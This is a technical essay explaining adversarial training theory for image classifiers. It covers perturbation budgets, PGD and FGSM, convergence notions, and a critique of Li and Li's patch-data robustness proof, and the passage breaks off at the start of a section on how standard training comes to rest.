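# When adversarial training provably finds robust classifiers in feature-learning models

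## Adversarial training and what a convergence proof can show

A small, deliberate change to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, even when the change is too faint for a person to notice. The changed image is called an adversarial example. The usual defence is adversarial training, which searches at every step for changes that make the current network misclassify its inputs, then fits the network to the changed inputs instead of the originals.

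*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) is an early demonstration of both the problem and the defence. Shifting a photograph's pixel values by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed the label given by the image classifier GoogLeNet. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, shifts of 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. Adversarial training reduced this to 17.9%.

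Those are experimental results, as is most of what people know about adversarial training. More recently theorists have proved, for simplified data and small networks, that the procedure ends in a classifier which no permitted change can fool. How much such a theorem is worth depends on which changes count as permitted, and on what "ends in" means. (The phrase "converges to a robust solution" can stand for at least four different claims, and some of them are quite weak.)

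### The perturbation budget

A classifier here computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. For an input x with true class y, a perturbation δ produces an adversarial example if the classifier predicts a class other than y for x + δ and δ has size at most ε, the perturbation budget. Under the l-infinity norm, the size of δ is the largest change to any single coordinate, so the attacker may change every coordinate at once by up to ε in either direction. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers usually set ε = 8/255, which is eight brightness levels out of 255.

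Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats this norm as a threat model, an explicit statement of the attacker's power that other researchers can reproduce. Nobody thinks the norm captures what people can and cannot see. The choice of norm has a large mathematical consequence because many tiny changes can add up.

Consider a filter, meaning one weight vector w, whose response to an input x is the sum of the products w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. Let w = (2, −1, 0.5) and x = (1, 1, 1), so the response is 1.5. An attacker with ε = 0.1 wants to lower it. The best move is to push each coordinate against the sign of its weight, δ = (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), which changes the response by −0.2 − 0.1 − 0.05 = −0.35. No allowed perturbation does better, since coordinate j can contribute at most ε times |wⱼ|. And 0.35 is exactly ε times 3.5, where 3.5 = 2 + 1 + 0.5 is the sum of the absolute weights,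 known as the l1 norm of w. In general:

the largest change in response = ε‖w‖₁, which the attacker achieves with δ = ±ε·sign(w).

In the example a budget of about 0.43 would wipe out the response altogether.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed how this effect grows with dimension. If a filter has n weights of average absolute size m, an attacker who moves each coordinate by at most ε can shift its response by εmn, which grows with n for a fixed m. Two filters in 10,000 dimensions, both of Euclidean length 1, illustrate the difference this can make. One has a single weight of 1 and zeros elsewhere, so its l1 norm is 1. The other has 10,000 weights of 0.01, so its l1 norm is 100. A signal of strength s that points along the filter produces a response of s in either case. To cancel it, the attacker needs ε = s against the first filter but only ε = s/100 against the second. Filters of the same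 length can therefore differ greatly in robustness, depending on how their weight is distributed over the coordinates.

### Searching for the worst perturbation

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

minimise over the weights θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

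Here L is the loss, which is large when the network does badly. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. In practice, the trainer averages the loss over a finite training set and alternates between computing perturbations for the current weights and taking a gradient step on the weights at the perturbed inputs.

For logistic regression, where a single weight vector w with offset b separates classes y = +1 and y = −1, the l1 rule solves the inner problem exactly. The attacker lowers the margin y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁, and training minimises the average of log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))). Networks with more than one layer generally have no such formula, so the trainer approximates the solution. In these networks, the same perturbation δ acts on many filters, their responses pass through a nonlinear function, and the best δ for one filter may be a poor choice for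 another.

The approximation that takes the least computation is a one-step attack, such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every coordinate by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss, giving x + ε·sign(∇ₓL). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of this kind and recomputes the gradient each time. After each step, it moves any coordinate that is more than ε from its original value back within that limit. According to *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of fast adversarial training methods, training with PGD is the de facto standard, and the faster methods exist because PGD is slow.

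The central proof on this subject, in Li and Li's *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024), uses an attack that takes one gradient step and then clips each coordinate at ε. The step keeps the size of the gradient as well as its sign, so a coordinate with a very small gradient moves by less than ε. Li and Li would have preferred to use the exact worst-case perturbation, but could not derive it in closed form for their nonlinear network.

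Mądry and colleagues tested how good such approximations are by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but conceded that their experiments could not rule out isolated perturbations with a far higher loss.

### Four meanings of "converges to a robust solution"

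A convergence result for adversarial training might establish any of the following.

- *Falling loss.* The average loss on the perturbed training inputs goes down, perhaps towards zero.
- *Resistance to the training attack.* The network classifies every training input correctly after the perturbation that the training attack computes.
- *Robustness on the training set.* The network classifies every training input correctly under every perturbation within the budget.
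- *Low robust test error.* For a fresh input from the same distribution, the probability that some perturbation within the budget leads to a misclassification is close to zero.

A falling loss is a weak guarantee because it is an average. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A misclassified input has a loss of at least log 2 ≈ 0.69, since the correct class then has probability at most one half. With 1,000 training inputs, an average loss of 0.05 therefore allows up to 72 misclassified inputs. A loss bound guarantees that the network resists the training attack on all 1,000 only if the bound is below 0.69/1,000.

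In practice, the most visible example of a network resisting one attack but not every allowed perturbation is catastrophic overfitting, an abrupt collapse in robustness that sometimes occurs partway through training against one-step attacks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10 against FGSM at ε = 8/255. Within one epoch (one pass through the training data), accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, while the network still resisted FGSM. In a repeat run with weights saved every 100 batches, the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00 across the collapse, so the one-step attack no longer approximated the PGD attack's direction. Accuracy under three-step PGD was also misleading, rising to 86% as robustness to ten-step PGD disappeared.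 Pan measured robustness on held-out images, so the results compare attacks but do not directly show robustness on the training inputs, though there is little reason to expect that the training images fared much better.

Even a perfect optimiser would not necessarily close this gap. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, points out that the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy need not cause an error. Suppose there are ten classes and two available perturbations. Under the first, the correct class gets probability 0.11, eight others get 0.10 each and the last gets 0.09, so the prediction is still correct and the loss is 2.2. Under the second, the correct class gets 0.49 and a wrong class gets 0.51, so the prediction is wrong but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises the loss therefore picks the first perturbation, even though only the second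 causes an error.

This does not contradict the guarantee that Mądry and colleagues attach to their objective, that a small adversarial loss rules out every allowed attack. If the true maximum loss over the budget is below log 2, no allowed perturbation can cause an error. But training computes only a lower bound on that maximum. Zhao therefore separates attacks from certificates. A failed attack may have missed a better perturbation, whereas a certificate is a proof that covers every perturbation in the set. A theorem about all ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε is a kind of certificate. The "robust accuracy" in an experiment is normally accuracy against a particular attack, so it is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

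The remaining question is whether robustness on training inputs carries over to fresh ones. Robey trained a network on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD. Its accuracy on perturbed test images jumped when the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, then declined as training continued. This decline is called robust overfitting. It can arise when each training input carries its own random noise and a network with enough capacity uses that noise to recognise the input, which doesn't help on new inputs. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reviews results showing that robust learning can require significantly more labelled data than standard learning, even in simple data models.

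(To be pedantic, a low robust test error does not logically imply robustness on the training set. A classifier could fail on a handful of training points and be right nearly everywhere else. It is the stronger claim in the sense that matters to anybody who wants to use the classifier.)

Li and Li prove both that the trained network resists every allowed perturbation on its training inputs and that its robust test error tends to zero. Training uses only the one-step attack, so their proof has to show that robustness to the training attack extends to all allowed perturbations, which it did not for Pan's network.

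### Why theorists plant features

A proof that adversarial training finds a robust classifier has to establish which weights gradient descent reaches, because many settings of a network's weights usually fit the training data, and only some of them are robust. Nobody can yet write such a proof for photographs, because nobody can list the patterns a network might learn, let alone determine which of them survive a perturbation.

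A feature-learning model avoids the difficulty by construction. The theorist picks certain directions in input space, called features, and builds each input out of them plus random noise. The inner product of a filter and a feature then measures how much of that feature the filter has learned. In Li and Li's data, each class has one robust feature u and one non-robust feature v, and a filter for that class stays close to A·u + B·v plus noise throughout training. The theorist can therefore track two numbers per filter, A and B, instead of thousands of weights. Because the theorist decides in advance which features exist and how strong they are, a proof in such a model can show that adversarial training selects the robust feature when there is one, but not that photographs contain such features.

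Much of the earlier theory of neural networks took a different route, through what researchers call the lazy regime. If a network is wide enough and suitably scaled, Zhao explains, its weights need to move only a little in order to fit the data. The network then stays close to its first-order approximation around the initial weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

This is linear in θ. Random initialisation fixes the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀), which acts as a description of the input x, and training only learns how to weight its entries. The inner products of these gradients for pairs of inputs form the neural tangent kernel, and the training error shrinks exponentially at a rate that depends on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. The filters themselves hardly change during training.

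Width alone does not force this behaviour. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) attributes it to specific choices of parametrisation, and notes that other infinite-width limits are not lazy and can perform better. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) adds that large initial weights can cause it, and so can a mismatch in weight size between layers, even when the weights start small. The description "no feature learning" is also somewhat disputed. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) accepts that individual weights converge to their initial values as width grows, but proposes a definition under which features still evolve.

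The difference has a concrete effect on robustness. Li and Li draw each initial weight at random with variance 1/d, where d is the number of coordinates a filter looks at. Such a filter has a Euclidean length of about 1 and an l1 norm of about 0.8√d, which is 80 when d = 10,000, so it is the spread-out, fragile kind. Each feature in their model lies on one coordinate axis, so a filter that grows strongly along a feature becomes more concentrated, while one that stays near its starting point remains spread out. Lazy networks may still be robust, because the responses of many random filters can partly cancel. Theorists have also proved results about adversarial training in the lazy regime, but those results cannot describe a filter turning from one feature towards another.

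### "Much larger than" and "with high probability"

Theorems in this area are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as d grows without limit. When Li and Li assume that the robust feature's strength α is much larger than the non-robust feature's strength β (written α ≫ β), they mean that the ratio α/β eventually exceeds every constant. A ratio of log d qualifies, although it is only 4.6 at d = 100, while a ratio that stays at 1,000 does not. An experiment at a single fixed d therefore cannot satisfy or violate the assumption. The notation A = Θ(B) means that the ratio of A to B stays between two positive constants, which the theorem usually leaves unspecified.

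Li and Li use "with high probability" to mean with probability at least 1 − exp(−c·log²d) for some constant c > 0. The failure probability therefore shrinks faster than any power of d. The proof requires that nothing go wrong in any of the noise vectors, and since their number is polynomial in d, the failure probabilities still add up to something negligible. The unspecified constant matters a good deal at realistic sizes. When d = 100, the bound on the failure probability is about 6 in 10 billion if c = 1, but about 12% if c = 0.1.

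The conclusions are also asymptotic. In Li and Li's theorem, the robust test error is o(1), meaning that it tends to zero as d grows, after a number of training steps polynomial in d for a given learning rate. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states its result for adversarial training in the same form, for both robust training error and robust test error. Neither theorem gives a value for the error at any particular d. Li and Li's theorem also involves two separate probabilities. "With high probability" refers to the draw of the training set, so the conclusion can fail on an unlucky sample. The robust test error is a probability over the draw of a fresh input, after training on a sample for which the conclusion holds.

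## Which perturbation budgets leave a robust classifier to find

Adversarial training can find a robust classifier only if one exists, so it makes sense to settle existence before analyzing gradient descent. With planted features, this mostly means calculating from the feature strengths and the budget ε whether any function is correct under every allowed perturbation, and then whether the network in the proof can compute such a function. For Li and Li's data, robust functions exist over a fairly wide range of budgets. It is much less clear whether their network can compute one, because it sums its responses over all the patches.

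### Li and Li's patch data

An input X is a list of P patches, each of them a vector with d coordinates. A patch plays the role of a small square of an image. The label y is one of k equally likely classes, and each class j has a robust feature u_j and a non-robust feature v_j. Every feature is a vector of length 1 along a coordinate axis, and no two features share an axis. (This favours the defender, since a signal spread over many coordinates takes a much smaller budget to cancel.)

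To generate an input of class y, choose n_R patches to carry the robust feature and let the remaining n_N = P − n_R carry the non-robust one. Then set

x_p = α·u_y + ξ_p in a robust-feature patch,

x_p = β·v_y + ξ_p in a non-robust-feature patch,

where ξ_p is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_n in each coordinate. (Strictly speaking, α and β vary at random from patch to patch. Li and Li assume that they stay close to their averages, so it does no harm to treat them as constants.)

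There are two conditions on these numbers:

- *Strength:* α ≫ β.
- *Density:* n_R·α^τ ≪ n_N·β^τ for some exponent τ.

The definition allows any τ ≥ 0, and with τ = 0 the density condition only compares the numbers of patches. But the analysis assumes τ ≥ 3, which is far more demanding. If α is ten times β, there must be well over a thousand non-robust patches for every robust one. The exponent comes from the training dynamics, because the network roughly cubes small responses and the two features therefore compete through sums of cubes early in standard training. Li and Li give the example of a photograph in which a few patches show a cat's ears, while the others show texture and background that look like noise to a person.

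Li and Li choose β to be of the same order as σ_n√d, the typical length of the noise vector in a patch. With d = 10,000 and σ_n = 0.01, that length is 1. In a non-robust patch with β = 1, the signal is then about as long as the noise vector, but a filter pointing exactly along v_y picks up a signal of 1 against noise of 0.01. The budget ε is also of this order, so the attacker can move each coordinate by about 100 times the noise in it, and noise therefore plays only a small part in the calculations below.

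### The network and two ways to set its weights

The network has m filters per class, and the score of class i is

F_i(X) = the sum, over the m filters r and the P patches p, of φ(w_{i,r}·x_p).

The activation function φ is a smoothed ReLU (a ReLU replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged). It equals 0 for z ≤ 0, z³/(3ϱ²) for z between 0 and a small number ϱ, and z − 2ϱ/3 for z ≥ ϱ. There is no bias term, so a filter's response does not have to exceed a trainable threshold to count.

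Before turning to training, Li and Li consider two networks with one filter per class, each multiplied by a large factor γ.

Proposition 3.1 is about the network that uses only non-robust features, w_i = γv_i. On an unperturbed input of class y, the filter for y responds with γβ in each of the n_N non-robust patches, and the other filters respond only to noise. The gap between the scores grows with γ, so the training loss goes to zero as γ increases. An attacker who doesn't know the weights can pick another class y′ at random and, in each non-robust patch, subtract β·v_y and add ε·v_{y′}. These changes lie on different axes, so no coordinate moves by more than ε if ε ≥ β. The filter for y then responds only to noise, while the filter for y′ responds with about γε in each of the n_N patches, so the network predicts y′ on all but a vanishing fraction of inputs.

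According to Proposition 3.2, the robust test error of the network built on robust features, w_i = γu_i, tends to zero. The attacker can lower the true class's response in a robust patch from γα to γ(α − ε), so F_y is still at least about n_R·γ(α − ε). For any other class, the response in a single patch is at most γε plus noise, so that class's score is at most P·φ(γ(ε + noise)). Li and Li then drop the factor P, treating it as a constant, and conclude from α ≫ ε that the true class has the higher score.

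Both networks can bring the standard training loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the loss alone cannot determine which one gradient descent will approach.

### Budgets at which some classifier is robust

In the appendix, Li and Li state the budget regime as α ≫ ε > β. The lower bound makes sense because an attacker with ε ≥ β can erase v completely. But a budget of β/2 is already enough to defeat a classifier that relies on v alone. The attacker can then set every v coordinate in every patch to β/2 (plus the existing noise) for an input of any class, so the v coordinates hold no information about the label.

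The same trick with u gives an upper limit. Let Z be the input with α/2 on every robust-feature coordinate of every patch, β/2 on every non-robust-feature coordinate, and zeros everywhere else. Without noise, every input of every class is within α/2 of Z, since each coordinate differs by α/2, β/2 or nothing. An attacker with ε ≥ α/2 can therefore turn any input into Z. The classifier has to give Z some label, and that label is wrong for k − 1 of the k classes. With noise, the attacker makes the same shifts and ends up with Z plus noise, which has the same distribution whatever the class was. So every classifier, however large or cleverly trained, has a robust test error of at least 1 − 1/k. (Li and Li's own simulation uses α = 2 and ε = 1.2, which is beyond this limit.)

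A simple robust classifier exists when the perturbation budget ε is below α/2. It scores each class by the largest value of that class's u coordinate across all patches, then predicts the class with the highest score. The true class scores at least α − ε and any other class at most ε, and α − ε exceeds ε exactly when ε < α/2. Noise lowers the workable budget slightly.

The α/2 limit is an instance of a general fact about separated classes. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) has a proof that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is correct under every perturbation of size up to r. Li and Li cite this paper when they call their own budget small, on the grounds that typical budgets are well below the distance between classes. For two classes A and B, Li (2025), in *Theoretical Understanding of Adversarial Examples*, a talk by the first author of the patch-data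 paper, gives such a classifier explicitly, as the sign of

(dist(x, B) − dist(x, A)) / (dist(x, B) + dist(x, A)).

Existence in this sense is a weak guarantee, because it doesn't limit the size of the network that computes the function. The talk also includes a theorem that, for some well-separated data, a ReLU network needs a number of parameters exponential in the dimension to achieve low robust test error, even though a linear classifier separates the unperturbed classes. Patch data require a far smaller network, because the rule in the previous paragraph only reads k·P coordinates and takes maxima.

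### The attack that adds another class's robust feature

Unfortunately, the network in Proposition 3.2 uses a sum rather than a maximum. The attacker can weaken u_y in the few patches that have it and also add ε·u_{y′} to every patch, including the non-robust ones, because the budget applies to each coordinate separately.

For large γ the activation is effectively linear. Divide all scores by γ and ignore the noise. After this attack the true class has n_R(α − ε) and class y′ has P·ε. So the summing network is robust only if

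n_R(α − ε) > P·ε, or equivalently ε < n_R·α/(n_R + P).

This cannot hold in the regime that Li and Li assume, as a short calculation from their definitions shows. (The calculation is not theirs.)

1. Robustness requires n_R·α > (n_R + P)·ε.
2. The budget is at least β, and P = n_R + n_N. Substituting both gives n_R·α > (2n_R + n_N)·β, so α/β > 2 + n_N/n_R.
3. The density condition gives (α/β)^τ < n_N/n_R. Since α/β is above 1 and τ is at least 3, α/β itself must also be below n_N/n_R.

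Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other even if "≪" is read only as "<". Any τ ≥ 1 would produce the same contradiction.

Changing α or n_N to satisfy one condition can violate the other by a wider margin. Take n_R = 1, n_N = 15, β = 1 and ε = 1.1. To withstand the attack, the summing network needs α above 17 × 1.1 = 18.7. But then α³ is about 6,539, so the density condition requires more than 6,539 non-robust patches instead of 15. The attacker can add u_{y′} to each of the extra patches, which raises the required α to about 7,200.

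Lowering the budget doesn't fix the argument either. With r = α/β and τ = 3, the largest budget the summing network can tolerate is below β·r/(2 + r³), which is never more than β/3 and shrinks roughly like β/r² as the robust feature gets stronger. A larger τ reduces the tolerable budget further. Under the corresponding attack on v, the summing network built on *non-robust* features tolerates budgets up to ε = n_N·β/(n_N + P), which is always more than β/3 when n_N exceeds n_R. So with this architecture and this attacker, the "non-robust" network tolerates the larger budget. It still fails before ε reaches β, so neither network is robust in the assumed regime.

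One might hope that the curved part of φ would help, since cubing favours one strong response over many weak ones. It doesn't help enough, whatever the value of γ. Multiplying the input of φ by a factor s ≥ 1 multiplies its output by at most s³. The true class's response in a robust patch is (α − ε)/ε times the response of class y′ in any patch, and for ε ≥ β this ratio is below α/β. The true class's score is therefore less than n_R(α/β)³ times what class y′ collects from one patch. By the density condition, n_R(α/β)³ is less than n_N, and class y′ collects from all P patches. (If α − ε is below ε, the true class is behind in every single patch anyway.)

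These calculations cover networks whose filters point along their own class's robust feature. They don't rule out a more intricate arrangement, such as one in which some filters of class y′ offset those of class y. But in Li and Li's analysis, adversarial training ends with filters dominated by u, so the simple network is the relevant one for their training theorem. Their training attack also puts little pressure on the network to move away from this simple form, because it follows the gradient of the true class's score alone. It therefore weakens u_y and v_y but barely affects the features of other classes.

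### Treating the number of patches as a constant

The proof of Proposition 3.2 avoids this problem by removing the factor P from the bound that Li and Li derive for a rival class. This is valid if P stays bounded while α/ε grows without limit, and their appendix lists P = Θ(1) among its assumptions. Under those two assumptions, n_R·α outgrows P·ε, and the proposition follows.

The density condition rules out a bounded P. By the paper's definition of "≪", the ratio of n_N·β^τ to n_R·α^τ must tend to infinity. Since α is larger than β, n_N/n_R must also tend to infinity, and so must P. The argument for Proposition 3.2 therefore works if P is constant, but not under the density condition, which makes P grow too fast.

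Defending the paper by reading these symbols as shorthand for "several times larger" would make the problem worse, because P would then be an actual number such as 16, and leaving out a factor of 16 can reverse the comparison. Li and Li do remark that the relationships between the hyperparameters matter more than the particular choices, which is reasonable in general but doesn't justify the looser reading here.

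The version Li and Li published at ICLR 2025 has the same data model, network and propositions. Li presented the training theorems again in April 2025 without changing this point, and no correction seems to have appeared since.

### Sum, maximum and threshold

The problem lies in how the network combines patches, as a numerical example shows. Let n_R = 1, n_N = 15, α = 2.4, β = 1 and ε = 1.1. The budget ε is above β, so the attacker can erase v, but it is below α/2 = 1.2, so a robust classifier still exists. The density condition with τ = 3 narrowly holds in the ordinary sense, because 2.4³ ≈ 13.8 is less than 15.

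The attacker lowers the true class's response in its one robust patch from 2.4 to 1.3 and gives a rival class a response of 1.1 in all 16 patches. Whether the classifier still picks the true class depends on how it combines these 17 responses.

| How the classifier combines patches | True class | Rival class | Largest budget it tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.3 | 17.6 | 0.14 |
| Sum of cubes | 2.2 | 21.3 | 0.68 |
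| Maximum | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Subtract 1.2, set negatives to zero, then sum | 0.1 | 0 | 1.2 |

The maximum works because sixteen responses of 1.1 count for no more than a single one, and the threshold works because each of the sixteen is too weak to count at all. At ε = 1.1, any threshold between about 1.09 and 1.3 works, but exactly α/2 is best because it tolerates every budget up to the limit for all classifiers. Replacing the cube with a high enough power also works, and in this example the lowest whole power for which the sum favours the true class is 17.

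Noise narrows these margins. Under attack, the maximum rule has a gap of 1.3 − 1.1 = 0.2. If β equals σ_n√d, then at d = 10,000, σ_n is 0.01 and the largest of the rival's sixteen noise terms averages about 0.02, which is harmless. At d = 100, σ_n is 0.1 and that average rises to 0.18, nearly the whole gap, so the maximum rule fails on a large share of inputs. Robustness right up to α/2 therefore holds only in high dimensions.

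A bias term is enough to give a network such a threshold. Li uses one in the talk for a different data model, in which inputs form clusters around orthogonal centres and the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The robust network for that model has one neuron per cluster, with a bias that filters out noise and the influence of other clusters. The patch network has no bias, and its smoothed ReLU is a poor substitute because the curved region ends at ϱ, and as the filters grow, weaker and weaker inputs produce responses beyond ϱ.

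The difference between sums and maxima under l-infinity perturbations also matters in certified robustness. A function is 1-Lipschitz in this norm if moving every coordinate by at most ε changes its output by at most ε. The maximum of P numbers has this property, but their sum can change by P·ε. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) studies networks made 1-Lipschitz layer by layer. The absolute values of the weights into each neuron add up to at most 1, and the activation function acts on each neuron separately with slope at most 1. For tasks as basic as the logical OR of n binary inputs, the paper constructs datasets on which no such network can certify a radius above 1/(2n), although other 1-Lipschitz functions certify 1/2. It also proves that when these networks approximate the maximum of n numbers between 0 and 1, their worst-case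 error is at least 1/2 − 1/(2n). The constant function 1/2 does almost as well, with a worst-case error of 1/2.

Whether any patch contains this class's robust feature is an OR question, so the parallel is close. But the result of Zhang and colleagues covers only certificates for constrained networks, not robustness in general. Their certificate is half the gap between the top two scores, divided by the Lipschitz constant. In the example, the maximum has a clean gap of 2.4 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, which certifies robustness up to 1.2, the best possible value. The threshold network is also robust up to 1.2, but its clean gap of 1.2 and Lipschitz constant of 16 certify only 0.0375. An ordinary network can be robust without having a small Lipschitz constant, so their theorem does not exclude a robust sum with thresholds.

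The result could also be repaired without changing the architecture. One could restrict the attacker to weakening features that are already present. The summing network then tolerates budgets almost up to α, because rival classes respond only to noise. But this attacker is much weaker than the one in Proposition 3.2, which covers every perturbation within the budget. Alternatively, one could drop the density condition and require ε < n_R·α/(n_R + P) directly, but this would remove the condition that makes standard training favor the non-robust feature.

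A similar count applies to later patch models. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, an input has one signal patch at a random position, which holds +αu for one class and −αu for the other, and the other patches hold noise. The paper summarizes its budget condition as σ_n < ε < α. But two inputs of opposite classes with their signals in different patches are only α apart if no noise entry is larger than α, so here too no classifier is robust once ε reaches α/2. The paper's network adds up cubes that keep their sign. If its filters lie along u, an attacker who pushes the u coordinate of every patch towards the wrong class leaves a score proportional to (α − ε)³ − (P − 1)ε³. With P = 16 patches, this stays positive only for ε below about 0.29α.

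## How standard and adversarial training learn features, step by step

The problem with sums over patches concerns the network at the end of training. The most illuminating part of Li and Li's paper is its account of how gradient descent gets there. Let A measure a filter's growth along the robust feature, and B its growth along the non-robust feature v. Under standard training, B far outpaces A, which hardly changes. Under adversarial training, B also leads at first, but it stalls once the attack erases v, and A then overtakes it.

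### The two theorems

Li and Li state one theorem for standard training and one for adversarial training. Each describes the network F after T = Θ(poly(d)/η) steps of gradient descent from random weights, where η is the learning rate. Both theorems hold for sufficiently large d, with high probability over the training set Z.

Li and Li check which features a network has learned by taking a fresh input and replacing every feature of one type with zeros. X_N is the input with only its non-robust features left, and X_R is the input with only its robust features left.

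Theorem 4.3 says that after standard training:

- *Training inputs:* F_y(X) > F_i(X) for every (X, y) in Z and every class i ≠ y.
- *Non-robust features:* P[argmax_i F_i(X_N) ≠ y] = o(1).
- *Standard test error:* P[argmax_i F_i(X) ≠ y] = o(1).
- *Robust test error:* P[argmax_i F_i(X + Δ) ≠ y] = 1 − o(1), where Δ is the attack from Proposition 3.1, which replaces v_y with the non-robust feature of a random other class.

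So the network classifies nearly every new input correctly, and would still do so without any of the robust features. After the attack, it misclassifies nearly every input.

Theorem 4.4 says that after adversarial training:

- *Training inputs:* F_y(X + Δ) > F_i(X + Δ) for every (X, y) in Z, every Δ with ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε and every class i ≠ y.
- *Robust features:* P[argmax_i F_i(X_R) ≠ y] = o(1).
- *Robust test error:* P[some Δ with ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε gives argmax_i F_i(X + Δ) ≠ y] = o(1).

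The patch-counting argument in the previous section casts doubt on the first and last of these claims. The growth of A and B directly supports only the middle one.

Li and Li first prove both theorems without noise, averaging over the whole data distribution instead of a training set. They then argue that noise changes little. Every training input of class i pushes the filters along the same u_i and v_i, whereas the noise in one input enters the average with weight 1/N, where N is the number of training inputs. They conclude that the inner product of a filter with any noise vector stays around its initial size of 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The derivations below leave noise out.

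### One step of standard training

Let p_i be the probability that the network gives to class i. For an input of class i, one gradient step on the cross-entropy loss changes a filter w of that class by

η·(1 − p_i)·[ the sum over patches of φ′(w·x_p)·x_p ].

The factor 1 − p_i measures how far the network is from being certain of the right answer, and φ′ is the slope of the activation function. For an input of any other class, −p_i replaces 1 − p_i in the expression.

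Only inputs of class i contain u_i or v_i, and they make up 1/k of the data. In a robust-feature patch the filter's response is αA, and in a non-robust-feature patch it is βB. Treating α and β as constants, this gives Lemma 5.1:

A increases by (η/k)·(1 − p_i)·n_R·φ′(αA)·α,

B increases by (η/k)·(1 − p_i)·n_N·φ′(βB)·β.

A filter of class i also has components along the features of other classes, but these can't grow. If the component along u_j is positive, inputs of class j reduce it. If it is negative, the response is also negative, so φ′ is zero and the component doesn't change. The same holds for v_j. Likewise, a filter that starts with a negative A never learns u_i in the noiseless model.

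Now for the exponent. For responses z between 0 and ϱ, the slope of the smoothed ReLU is z²/ϱ². Write c for (η/k)·(1 − p_i)/ϱ². The updates become

A increases by c·n_R·α³·A²,

B increases by c·n_N·β³·B².

Two of the three factors of α come from the slope, and the third comes from the patch itself. The square appears because φ is almost flat where a filter barely responds to a feature, so the feature barely changes the filter. These formulas also explain the density condition with τ = 3, which means that B has a much higher growth rate than A. With the values from Li and Li's simulation (n_R = 1, n_N = 15, α = 2, β = 1), the growth rates are 1 × 2³ = 8 for A and 15 × 1³ = 15 for B.

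### Why the faster feature takes everything

With a rate of 15 for B against 8 for A, B's lead becomes far larger if each number grows in proportion to the *square* of its current value than if it grows in proportion to the value itself, like money at compound interest. With compound growth, A would have grown about 12-fold by the time B had grown 100-fold.

The easiest way to see this is to follow 1/A and 1/B. When B increases by 15c·B² and the steps are small, 1/B falls by 15c, whatever B is. Similarly, 1/A falls by 8c. The factor c changes over training as the network becomes more certain, but it is always the same for both. So as long as both responses are below ϱ,

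1/A₀ − 1/A = (8/15)·(1/B₀ − 1/B),

where A₀ and B₀ are the starting values. Suppose both start at x. When B reaches 100x, the right-hand side is (8/15) × 0.99/x = 0.528/x. That leaves 1/A = 0.472/x, so A is about 2.1x. It has only about doubled. Even if B could keep growing like this forever, A would never get beyond 15/7 ≈ 2.14 times its starting value.

B is small for nearly all of the time it takes to grow. Its first doubling takes half of that time, its second takes a quarter, and so on. A modest difference in growth rates is therefore enough to leave A near its starting value.

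Starting values matter as much as rates. Let

L = (n_N·β³·B₀)/(n_R·α³·A₀).

If L is above 1, B gets away and A never exceeds A₀/(1 − 1/L). If L is below 1, the roles are reversed.

Li and Li get this step from the tensor power method, a lemma from Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*. The lemma is named after an algorithm for decomposing tensors, in which the components grow in the same way. Li and Li's version requires only a small lead, with L at least about 1 + 1/polylog(d), where polylog(d) means some power of log d. Under this condition, the slower number ends within a factor of polylog(d) of its starting value. The formula above gives the same result, since 1/(1 − 1/L) is about polylog(d) when the lead is that small.

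*The Mechanism of Prediction Head in Non-contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2022) has a variant for growth in proportion to the third power or higher, where a lead of log d is enough to keep the slower number within a small fraction of its starting value. *Towards understanding how momentum improves generalization in deep learning* (2022) has another variant, which bounds the waiting time. A number z that starts at z₀ and gains at least m·z² per step passes any fixed target within 3/(m·z₀) steps, plus a term that grows only logarithmically in the ratio of the target to z₀. The proof counts doublings, as above.

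Each class has m filters with random starting values, and A has the advantage in some of them. When A₀ and B₀ are both positive, the chance that A₀ is more than 15/8 times B₀ is about 31%. A would win in those filters if training went on long enough, but training doesn't, because the factor 1 − p_i depends on all the filters together. The largest A₀ and the largest B₀ among the m filters are of similar size, so the filter with the largest B₀ is normally the first to respond strongly. Its response raises the class score, which shrinks the updates of every other filter in the class, including those in which A was ahead.

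The smoothed ReLU causes this outcome. An ordinary ReLU has slope 1 for any positive response, so A would grow by n_R·α = 2 units for every n_N·β = 15 units that B grows. The filter would end up mostly along v, but with a noticeable component along u.

### How standard training comes to rest

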